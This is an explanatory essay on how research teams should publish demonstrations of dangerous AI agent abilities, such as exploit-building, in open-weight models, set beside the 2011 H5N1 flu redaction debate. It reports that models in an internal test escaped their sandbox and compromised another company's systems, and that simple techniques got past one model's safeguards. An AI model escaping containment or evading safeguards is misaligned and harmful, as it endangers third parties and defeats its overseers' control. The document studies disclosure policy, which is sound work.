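# Publishing demonstrations of dangerous AI agent abilities in openly available models

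## What these demonstrations are and how they can be published

Researchers who study AI misuse test whether models can carry out harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or installing working copies of themselves on other machines. Anyone can download and run some of the models that succeed. A team that demonstrates such an ability has evidence that software makers and governments may need, but also a working method that a criminal could copy. It has to decide whether to publish everything, including the code; publish the finding without the most useful details; share those details only with a few people it has vetted; or publish nothing.

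Training an AI model sets its weights, or parameters, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical values that define how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the more familiar term "open-source" often overstates what the developer has shared, because many developers release the weights but keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and people use it through an interface the developer controls.

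An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. It might run commands, read the results, change its plan and try again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its own definition that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight." The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is the agent harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. Two teams can download the same model and get very different results by using different harnesses. The consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, and that assessments should cover the model together with its harness, its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber defense, so it has reasons to stress the danger, but the technical point is widely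 shared.

When an agent is built on an open-weight model, the model is already public, but publishing a paper about the agent can still reveal the harness, the instructions and whatever the team learned about making them work.

### Demonstrations, scores and incidents

A demonstration is an experiment that shows a system has a dangerous ability by having it use that ability under controlled conditions. A recent example comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against the Firefox browser in an offline environment. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published security fixes that it had not yet delivered to users. From these fixes, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026.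 Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

A benchmark score is a different kind of evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports average success rates for models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on 70 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. Such scores are good for comparing models but are weaker evidence about harm, because an attacker has to string many steps together against a particular target, and a model may do well on individual steps but fail at the whole attack. AISI also runs what it calls cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. These come close to being demonstrations, though they have no human defenders fighting back.

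In a real incident, the system harms someone who never agreed to take part. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The intrusion began as a test, which is a reason to treat "under controlled conditions" as a claim that a team has to support. Incidents and demonstrations still pose different problems for deciding what to publish. After an incident, the victim knows that something happened and attackers may already have the method, whereas after a demonstration the team may be the only people who know.

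### Four forms of publication

An invented example shows what readers get in each case. Many village fairs hold a contest to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Suppose the organizers post a photograph of the jar a week ahead, and a team finds that an open-weight model, running in a harness the team wrote, can use the photograph to guess within three of the right number in 46 of 50 trials. This ability puts nobody in danger, but someone could use the agent to cheat at these contests.

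If the team publishes in full, a reader gets the paper, the name of the model, the harness, the instructions, the photographs and all fifty results. Another researcher can rerun the experiment and might discover that the team tested only round jars. Organizers can try the agent on their own photographs and see which ones it fails on. A cheat can also run the agent the same evening, without understanding how it works.

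Redaction means publishing the study without the details most useful for misuse. The reader learns that an agent built on a downloadable model guessed within three sweets 46 times out of 50, and perhaps that it did badly with frosted glass, but doesn't get the harness or the instructions. That is enough for an organizer to take the photographs down or buy a frosted jar, but a researcher who doubts the result has no good way to check it. A cheat learns that the method works but has to rebuild it. The team can choose how much to redact. If it also withholds the model's name, the cheat has to try several models.

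With vetted access, the general reader sees only the redacted paper, while people the team has checked can see the rest if they agree to conditions. An association of fair organizers might apply, explain what it wants the agent for and promise not to pass it on. This restores some of the outside checking that redaction loses, but somebody has to judge the applications, and one careless recipient can make everything public. Ordinary AI papers already use versions of vetted access. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates between language models, puts its "convince-wrong" templates behind a gated release plan with a separate license for each tier of access. The plan appears in a checklist attached to the paper, under a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. An agent harness is strictly neither data nor a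 model, so a team could answer that question honestly without considering its harness.

The team can also withhold the study, with or without a public notice. If it says nothing, organizers will keep posting photographs until someone less scrupulous makes the same discovery. If it announces that photographs of sweet jars are no longer safe without explaining why, organizers who trust the team can act on the warning, but those who don't trust it have no evidence to examine. The notice also tells a potential cheat that the attempt is worth making, which may be a good part of what someone who already has the model on a laptop was missing.

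Private warnings can go with any of these. The team could telephone the fair organizers a month before it publishes anything.

### Warning value and uplift

Debates about how to publish these demonstrations involve two quantities, warning value and uplift. Warning value is the protective action a publication prompts that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Uplift is the extra ability a would-be misuser gains from the publication, beyond what was already available. Both depend on what would have happened without the publication, so the paper alone isn't enough to judge either. Suppose a paper shows that an AI agent can count the sweets in a jar from a photograph, which would let people cheat in a guessing contest. If the contest's organizers had already decided to stop posting photographs, the paper has almost no warning value, however alarming its results. If a free app already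 counts sweets, the paper's uplift is close to zero.

It is easy to credit the Firefox article with a safety gain that came from a private report. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of October 27, days before their article appeared on October 30. The article's own value as a warning depends on whether software makers then shortened the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it, as the article urges. Firefox and Chrome were already shipping weekly updates, so the article could prompt less additional action from those two than its headline suggests, though other software makers may have had more room to improve.

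In its discussion of dangerous abilities in models, CSIS explains uplift by picturing a harmful outcome behind a gate of a certain height. Each actor has a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise or equipment. Uplift depends on which missing rungs a model supplies, and to whom. The same reasoning applies to papers. A published harness may add nothing for an intelligence agency that has built a better one, but a great deal for someone who can do little more than follow installation instructions.

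The Epoch AI team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. Once the setup existed, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Someone who received the whole setup could presumably avoid spending part of the $100,000, but how much is unclear, because a criminal wouldn't need to run careful experiments anyway.

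### Weights that nobody can recall

When a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in ordinary software, the maker can write a fix and send it to users. The developer of a closed AI model can watch for misuse, block accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works reliably once a model's weights are public. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems where nobody is watching, and that the developer permanently loses these means of control. Özcan and colleagues likewise write that such models come with "no undo button." A developer can release a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to switch.

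Any control a developer has over an open model comes before release. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This work seems to have had a modest effect. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals in their experiments.

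In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders had about five months before a downloadable model with similar abilities became available. A team that demonstrates something with an open-weight model can't vet who gets the model, and can only restrict access to its own additions.

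Closed models generally have a short head start over open-weight models. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models on a broad index of ability, but adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap is wider for hacking, where Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

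Withholding a paper therefore does not remove the ability from the model, and anyone with a copy can look for it. Withholding the paper keeps the harness and the know-how private only until someone else works them out, and it leaves defenders uninformed in the meantime. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that the provider cannot change or retire them. An experiment on a closed model may become impossible to repeat when the developer updates it, whereas anyone with the weights, including people with bad intentions, can repeat an experiment on an open model for years.

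### Why biology is the usual comparison

The question of whether to publish dangerous research came up in biology before it did in AI. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, such as easier spread between mammals, usually to understand a threat before it arises naturally. The written methods could help someone make the organism, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

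Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early and influential statement of the parallel in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford. At the time, machine-learning researchers shared most of their work by default, often including source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right to withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, and they named the debate over gain-of-function research as a model for the discussion that AI needed. They proposed ideas to investigate rather than rules. One was to assess risk before publication in areas of special concern. Another was to share some results only with organizations that met set criteria, such as good information security. A third was to let customers use an ability through a central provider without seeing how it worked, which is roughly how closed models now operate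 and is impossible with open weights.

The report warned that companies might cite misuse to justify secrecy when their real motive was competition, and it asked people who adopt new restrictions to give their reasons in public. It acknowledged that a determined and well-funded group could steal restricted code, but suggested that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable actors.

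The comparison with biology has two limits. First, a person with a recipe for a virus still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to finishing the multistage work. Software presents far fewer of these obstacles because a published harness already works, so full publication is riskier than the biological precedent suggests. Second, withholding a method achieves less when anyone can already get the open-weight model. A new strain of virus may exist in only one or two freezers, so withholding the method can keep others from obtaining it. Biology is useful as a precedent mainly because its debate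 was public, over two avian flu papers whose authors were asked in 2011 to leave out their methods.

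## The 2011 avian flu papers and the advice to redact them

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has devastated poultry farms in many countries since 1997. It rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases up to January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers showing that altered versions had spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the teams publish their conclusions but leave out the methods. It had never before recommended restricting a paper. In March 2012 it reversed its position and voted in favor of publishing both.

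### What the two teams found

The US government had asked for this research. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel to set priorities for work on avian flu, which called for experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread between people. NIH then funded several projects, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. If the experiments showed that the virus could evolve this way, governments would know the danger was real, and health officials might be able to look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses.

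Researchers can't deliberately test whether a deadly flu spreads between people, so they use ferrets, which they consider the best animal model of human flu. They keep healthy ferrets near infected ones but in separate cages, so any new infection must have come through the air.

Fouchier's team altered H5N1 itself. He described the results at a public meeting in Washington in February 2012, which Cohen (2012) covered for *Science* in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*. The team infected four ferrets, and the virus spread to three of four others in a neighboring cage. In a follow-up, it spread to both exposed ferrets. These small experiments were enough to show that airborne spread between mammals was possible. Fouchier said none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air became severely ill, although animals died after the researchers put very high doses into their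 lungs.

Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and the flu that caused the 2009 pandemic, also spread between ferrets in separate cages. According to Scientific American's *Mutant-Flu Paper Published*, it killed none of them, spread more slowly than the 2009 strain, and was still vulnerable to the drug Tamiflu and a prototype vaccine. The genes from the 2009 virus may have helped it spread, so the result is weaker evidence about what H5N1 could do on its own. The ferret experiments also could not establish whether either virus would spread between people.

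Few people outside the two teams had seen these results during the debate, and Fouchier's early descriptions were more frightening than his later ones. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, he reportedly said that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and in November he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." By February he was saying that it did not yet spread like seasonal flu. He did not answer *Science*'s request to discuss the discrepancy. Meanwhile, CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012) had repeated earlier accounts that Fouchier's virus killed the ferrets in all cases. The secrecy around the manuscripts made such errors hard to correct, so for months outsiders debated redacting the papers while mistaken about what they contained.

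### The Fink report and the board it produced

In October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to several American public figures. The government put billions of dollars into defenses against bioterrorism, much of it for research on pathogens, and Congress asked the National Academies how to oversee biology that could help an attacker as well as a doctor. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink answered in 2004 with the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee identified seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss with informed colleagues before carrying them out, or at least before publishing them in full. These were experiments that would:

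- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Fink's committee wanted existing university biosafety committees to review such experiments at the proposal stage, because much of the information may already have spread through conversations and conference talks by the time a scientist submits a paper. It left publication to the voluntary decisions of scientists and journals. The committee wrote that cutting an article's methods would violate the norm that other scientists can challenge any result, but that printing them might help a weapons program or a terrorist group. It opposed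 creating a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought vague rules would discourage valuable defensive research and do more harm than the occasional dangerous paper.

The committee also proposed a national advisory board, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered the NSABB in March 2004. According to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a report for Congress, the secretary of HHS appoints up to 25 voting members from biology, law, security and related fields, none of whom may be federal employees. Federal agencies, including the intelligence services, send representatives who don't vote. The board gives advice but has no power to stop a scientist or a journal from publishing.

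NSABB's main concern is dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In 2007 the board's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* proposed a way to decide how to communicate such results. A reviewer first asks how novel the information is, whether someone could misuse it directly, and whether any other information they would need is already available. The reviewer also considers how much skill and equipment misuse would take, how soon it could happen, and whether countermeasures exist. The reviewer then weighs these risks against what good the information could do and when. The possible outcomes vary in content (print the paper as it is, add context or remove details), timing (now, or after an agreed endpoint) and distribution (everyone, selected people with a "need to know,"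 or nobody). The board said that any restriction should be a rare exception.

In a footnote to that guidance, the board wrote that limiting distribution might be reasonable early in a project, for instance while officials prepare countermeasures, but that most scientific journals would not consider it. Four years later, the board asked two journals to accept a plan that depended on limited distribution.

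### The 1918 flu as a precedent

The board had faced a similar decision in its first year. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which had killed millions of people. The editors of *Science* had already consulted senior federal health officials, who thought the benefits of publishing far outweighed the risks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts that HHS Secretary Michael Leavitt insisted at the last minute that the board examine the work too. Shea writes that the board agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked for an accompanying editorial on the implications for biosecurity. *Science* published the reconstruction that October, and *Nature* published the last of the virus's gene sequences.

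Supporters of publishing the H5N1 papers could cite this decision. But Paul Keim, a microbiologist who was the board's acting chair in 2011, later said he wished the members had had more time to consider the 1918 work, which raised many of the same issues. He had "some regrets" about the decision because of the effect it would have had on policy. After the decision, the board still saw research only when it was complete and about to be published, too late to advise on whether anyone should do it.

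### From finished research to a recommendation

The same thing happened with H5N1. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel, told Scientific American that its members had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface." Keim thought they should have surfaced, because the experiments fell under at least two of Fink's headings by making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which species it could infect. In 2007 the board had urged the government to help institutions flag such risks at the start of a project. Scientists resisted what they saw as cumbersome new procedures, and the government largely did not act on the advice.

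Concern grew after Fouchier's talk in Malta. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. On October 12, 2011, eight members of the board began receiving both manuscripts, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, and recommended redaction on November 21.

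NIH announced the decision on December 20 in the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board wanted the authors to remove the methods and other details that would let someone with harmful intentions repeat the experiments. Keim told CIDRAP News, in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), that the details to be removed included some of the results. The board wanted to keep the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because it was a reason to prepare for a pandemic. It also asked the authors to explain the work's purpose and possible health benefits and to describe their safety and security measures. HHS agreed and sent these nonbinding recommendations to the authors and editors.

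The members gave their reasons in a statement that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had unanimously advised publishing the basic result without the methods because they believed this would bring the most benefit at the least risk. They expected the redacted papers to keep most of their value as a warning and lose most of their value to anyone seeking to cause harm. That would work only if health officials could act on the warning without the details, and whether they could was one of the main points in dispute.

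Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, and had sent *Science* a new version about a week before the announcement. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible or used strains that were already more transmissible. The pause was meant to allow an international discussion and did not settle what the journals would print.

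### Misuse and accidents

*The fight over flu* (2012) gives the views of ten experts, including Fouchier, Osterhaus and Steinbruner, whom *Nature* asked how to proceed. D. A. Henderson, of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, argued against publishing the details. He wrote that a virus that killed half its victims and spread like pandemic flu would be the ultimate biological weapon, and that nobody should publish a "blueprint" for it. Fouchier later reported that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, which weakens Henderson's argument. It does less to weaken the reasoning of Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, who had at first disliked the idea of redaction but became convinced that the work was too easy to repeat. After hearing that the virus was less deadly than reported, Casadevall told Cohen that he was still worried,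 because it could combine with other flu viruses and nobody knew what would result.

Kawaoka replied that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus of this kind. He argued that leaving out the details would not remove the danger and would make it harder for legitimate scientists to get them. These claims are in some tension. If a malicious scientist could fill the gaps from published work, a good flu laboratory presumably could too, and redaction would do little to hinder legitimate scientists. The claims are more consistent if the two groups need different things, because an attacker needs only one virus that works, while people monitoring wild viruses need to know which changes these two teams found.

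Keim conceded that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear weapons had, but he wanted to delay them to give work on vaccines and drugs a head start. Kwok-Yung Yuen, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Hong Kong, supported redaction for much the same reason. He wrote in *The fight over flu* that censorship would allow time to find and stockpile treatments and vaccines, though it would not stop a determined individual or government. This argument is more modest than Henderson's and, I think, stronger, but it depends on somebody using the time, and the board could not make anyone do so.

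Some people worried more about accidents than about terrorists. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board feared publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an escape more likely. Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester gave *Nature* a rough estimate of the general risk. They counted three documented escapes, all of the SARS virus, in a little over 300 laboratory-years of work on highly contagious pathogens since 2003. That is about a 1% chance per laboratory per year. With 42 such laboratories, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴², or 34%.

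By the same arithmetic, ten more laboratories would raise the figure to about 41%. The estimate is based on three events involving a single virus, and it assumes that all laboratories are equally careful. An escape also doesn't always start an epidemic. When two students in Beijing caught SARS in a laboratory in 2004, they infected seven other people, one of whom died. Still, the calculation shows why the number of laboratories matters even if everyone in them means well. Redaction could discourage new laboratories from starting, but it could not reduce the risk from the two that already had the viruses. Giving vetted scientists the methods might also bring back some of the risk.

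### Surveillance, vaccines and open science

The researchers argued for publishing the details mainly because health officials could then look for the same genetic changes in wild birds and other animals. Kawaoka noted that some of the changes had already turned up in H5N1 viruses circulating in certain countries. If officials knew which viruses were closest to spreading between mammals, they could concentrate on eradicating those and choose vaccine strains to match. Yuen agreed that this information was valuable, even though he favored redaction.

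More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that surveillance was not good enough to deliver this benefit soon, CIDRAP News reported. In the previous year, laboratories worldwide had submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database, and they often sequenced samples months or years after collecting them. Ilaria Capua, an animal flu expert in Italy, said that officials could not spot a mutation in real time and stop a pandemic "with the surveillance we have now." The experts still thought the research was a valuable warning and opened up important questions in basic science. Their objection supports the board's view that the general conclusion provided most of the immediate warning. It gives less support for withholding the details for years, because surveillance could improve.

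Scientific American reported during the review that the details could also let researchers test existing vaccines and antiviral drugs against the new strains before anything similar appeared in nature. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that Fouchier's virus was sensitive to antivirals and to some candidate vaccines, and Kawaoka said that current vaccines and drugs worked against his. But only the specialist laboratories doing this testing need the details, so the need for testing supports vetted access at least as well as full publication.

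Some objections concerned scientific freedom. Casadevall worried early on that one redaction would lead to others. David Fidler, who teaches international law at Indiana University, complained that the United States had funded the research "and then wanted to censor it." Keim insisted that the board was not censoring anyone and had only asked for a postponement to allow a broader discussion. That description doesn't fit the recommendation very well, because under the board's own 2007 guidance any delay was supposed to have a clearly defined endpoint, and the December announcement gave none.

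In *Nature*, Fouchier and his colleague Albert Osterhaus instead asked why one country should dominate a decision that affected everyone, though they said they were not questioning the recommendation itself. Most of the people who had died of H5N1 lived in Asia and the Middle East. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a related concern about a new international agreement on pandemic flu, which had taken effect in May 2011. Under the agreement, countries share virus samples and recipients share the benefits. In a statement that December, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the agreement, and also expressed deep concern about the risks of the research.

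### The journals' condition

Both journals were willing to consider redaction, provided that scientists who needed the missing information could still get it. Alberts said *Science*'s response would depend heavily on the government producing a written, transparent plan to give the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of legitimate public health work. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said full details of any analysis of flu viruses had to be available to researchers, and the journal was discussing how to arrange this. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to give access to people with a legitimate need.

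Somebody would have to decide who could see the redacted details. Yuen suggested giving the key genetic information to the directors of all the public health laboratories in WHO's surveillance network, once they had signed a confidentiality agreement. John Steinbruner, who directed a security studies center at the University of Maryland, proposed a fuller system in *The fight over flu*. An international committee, ideally under WHO, would approve readers and hold them accountable. Readers might see the papers only on a screen, and a database could record who had read them and what they did with the information. Steinbruner accepted that this would not prevent all misuse.

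Steinbruner also wanted to keep national security officials from controlling the process. He predicted that they would vet scientists by citizenship and tend to exclude people from countries where terrorists had found refuge. Some of those countries had already lost people to H5N1 and were among the most likely places for a natural pandemic to begin, so the vetting could exclude the scientists best placed to use the information. Because a binding international system would take time to negotiate, he asked WHO or a similar body to set up a temporary committee immediately. On January 20, 2012, two months after the board's recommendation, neither paper had appeared, and the US government was still looking for an appropriate way to share the details.

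## Why the advice was reversed in 2012

The board's plan to redact the papers depended on a system for giving the full text to scientists who needed it. Officials spent the first weeks of 2012 looking for one but did not find it. At the end of March the board met again and voted to publish. By then it had new information about the viruses and new evidence that the findings could be useful, and officials had told it that restricted sharing was impossible. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered, because the board considered them all at one two-day meeting.

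### The WHO meeting in Geneva

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, officials from NIH, Keim from the advisory board, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read each paper in full and in redacted form to judge what redaction would remove. WHO had asked them for a practical solution for these two papers, not a debate about dangerous research in general.

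According to the meeting's report, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted, restricted sharing would require somebody to set criteria for access, choose an organization to apply them, send the material securely and make sure recipients kept it secret. The participants saw no way to do this soon for people scattered across many countries and institutions. They also doubted that redaction would keep much from a capable attacker. Neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

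That last argument is incomplete. Enemark (2017) points out in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that publication also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. A less capable person might need that help even if an expert does not.

The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers because health officials needed the information urgently. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that everyone agreed a sharing system could not be set up quickly. The group preferred full publication, but only after WHO and others had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. Two participants, Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication. Fauci headed the NIH institute that had funded the work.

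Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the group's makeup inclined it against restrictions. Many of its members were scientists, and WHO wanted to protect its fragile agreement on sharing virus samples. Scientists who wrote the two papers also attended. These are fair reasons to discount the group's preference for publishing, but weaker reasons to doubt its practical finding, which Keim and Fauci also accepted.

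### Why nobody could share the full text selectively

Part of the problem was export-control law, which limits the international transfer of equipment and information that could help someone build weapons. Alice Gast, who had recently co-chaired an expert panel on the subject, explains in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share their results openly. If they agree to limit access for any reason, they lose the exemption.

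The board's request had therefore helped to create the obstacle. Once both teams had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, US and Dutch controls applied, and the scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Even for the board's March meeting, both governments had to issue special licenses so that foreign experts could read the new manuscripts. The experts read paper copies and handed them back. A permanent system serving flu laboratories around the world would presumably have needed far more such arrangements.

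Freedom-of-information law was another problem for any US agency that ran such a system. Anyone can request records that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The manuscripts weren't classified, so the agency would have needed another ground for refusing. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on."

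These obstacles kept officials from building a system for restricted sharing in a few months, with the papers already waiting at the journals, but they don't rule out the approach in general. Vetted access has worked in some later cases, and the WHO group itself said that the world might need such a mechanism in future.

### The March meeting and its votes

The Department of Health and Human Services reconvened the board on March 29 and 30. Members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, heard from flu experts and health officials, and received a classified security briefing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said they were also told that legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the details with only some people. They therefore had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all.

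All 18 voting members favored publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's in full as well, but the board asked for scientific clarifications first. It also said that Fouchier's paper should not add any information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread between mammals through the air.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority explained that it thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations they described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). This reassured the board, but the result came from only a handful of animals.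 The WHO report also notes that neither team had designed its experiments to measure how deadly the viruses were or how well they spread.

The majority argued that the papers were useful partly on the basis of unpublished data about how H5N1 was evolving in the field. The data strengthened the researchers' earlier argument that knowing the specific mutations would improve surveillance and vaccines. Kawaoka told CIDRAP News that his team had been able to explain how few changes a key protein in the circulating viruses would need to support airborne spread in ferrets. The board accepted that confirming these benefits would take more research. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less.

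The official account says little about the lack of a middle option. In its short statement after the vote, NSABB (2012) said that the additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation." The fuller report describes restricted sharing as an urgent need for the future but does not list its absence among the reasons for publishing these papers. Berns and Imperiale were more direct. Berns pointed to the failure to make redaction work. *One Study, Two Paths* presents that failure as a second factor, alongside the board's view that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. GBH, drawing on Imperiale's account, calls the missing option "one big reason" for publishing everything.

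If the board changed its advice because of the new facts, its original advice was a reasonable response to poor information, and better information corrected it. If it changed its advice because redaction was not an option, some members may still have thought redaction the best policy and voted for their second choice. The votes don't show which reason mattered, because nobody could vote for redaction. Twelve of the eighteen members voted to publish Fouchier's paper in full. If three of them had preferred redaction and been able to vote for it, full publication would have had nine votes and no majority. But the twelve could have joined the six who voted against publishing it at all, so they must at least have preferred full publication to none.

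Both the majority and the minority asked the government to build a controlled-access system quickly. The majority expected researchers to soon produce findings that should go only to people with a legitimate need for them.

### The dissenters' case and NIH's reply

The six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper concluded from the same experiments that the altered virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain it came from. They also thought the paper gave enough information for someone to misuse it soon. Kawaoka's work worried them less because it used less virulent strains. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether the ferrets that caught the virus through the air or those that received very large doses directly were the better guide to human infections, which nobody knew.

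The dissenters also doubted the benefits. H5N1 might evolve in nature by a different route from the one it took in the laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract officials from more important ones. Like the flu experts who had spoken to *Nature*, they thought existing surveillance was too slow to stop a pandemic. The majority's only direct answer was that it hoped better understanding would improve surveillance.

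Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, complained about the meeting in a letter leaked to the press. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter; Osterholm directs the university center that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred," though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and would be affected by the decision. He also objected that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke and nobody presented data on whether the mutations would help vaccine development. He called the security briefing useless, in part because it ignored the possibility that irresponsible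 scientists would repeat the experiments in poorly protected laboratories.

Osterholm also thought the board had only postponed the problem. At the meeting, Fouchier had described a further finding that was not in the manuscript, and Osterholm asked what the board would do differently when the paper reporting it arrived.

Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, answered these charges in late April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that NIH had sent members a draft agenda a week before the meeting and that Osterholm had not commented on it. She added that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance, that the board's own members were impartial experts, and that many of them had told her the security briefing was thorough. She also said Osterholm had confused the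 board's narrow task of advising on two manuscripts with the larger question of policy.

The two accounts conflict on one point. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm claimed to have recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, whereas Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions. Patterson's reply answers the charge that officials intended a particular result better than the complaint that the evidence was one-sided. For example, a WHO official could describe surveillance, but WHO's own meeting had already favored publishing.

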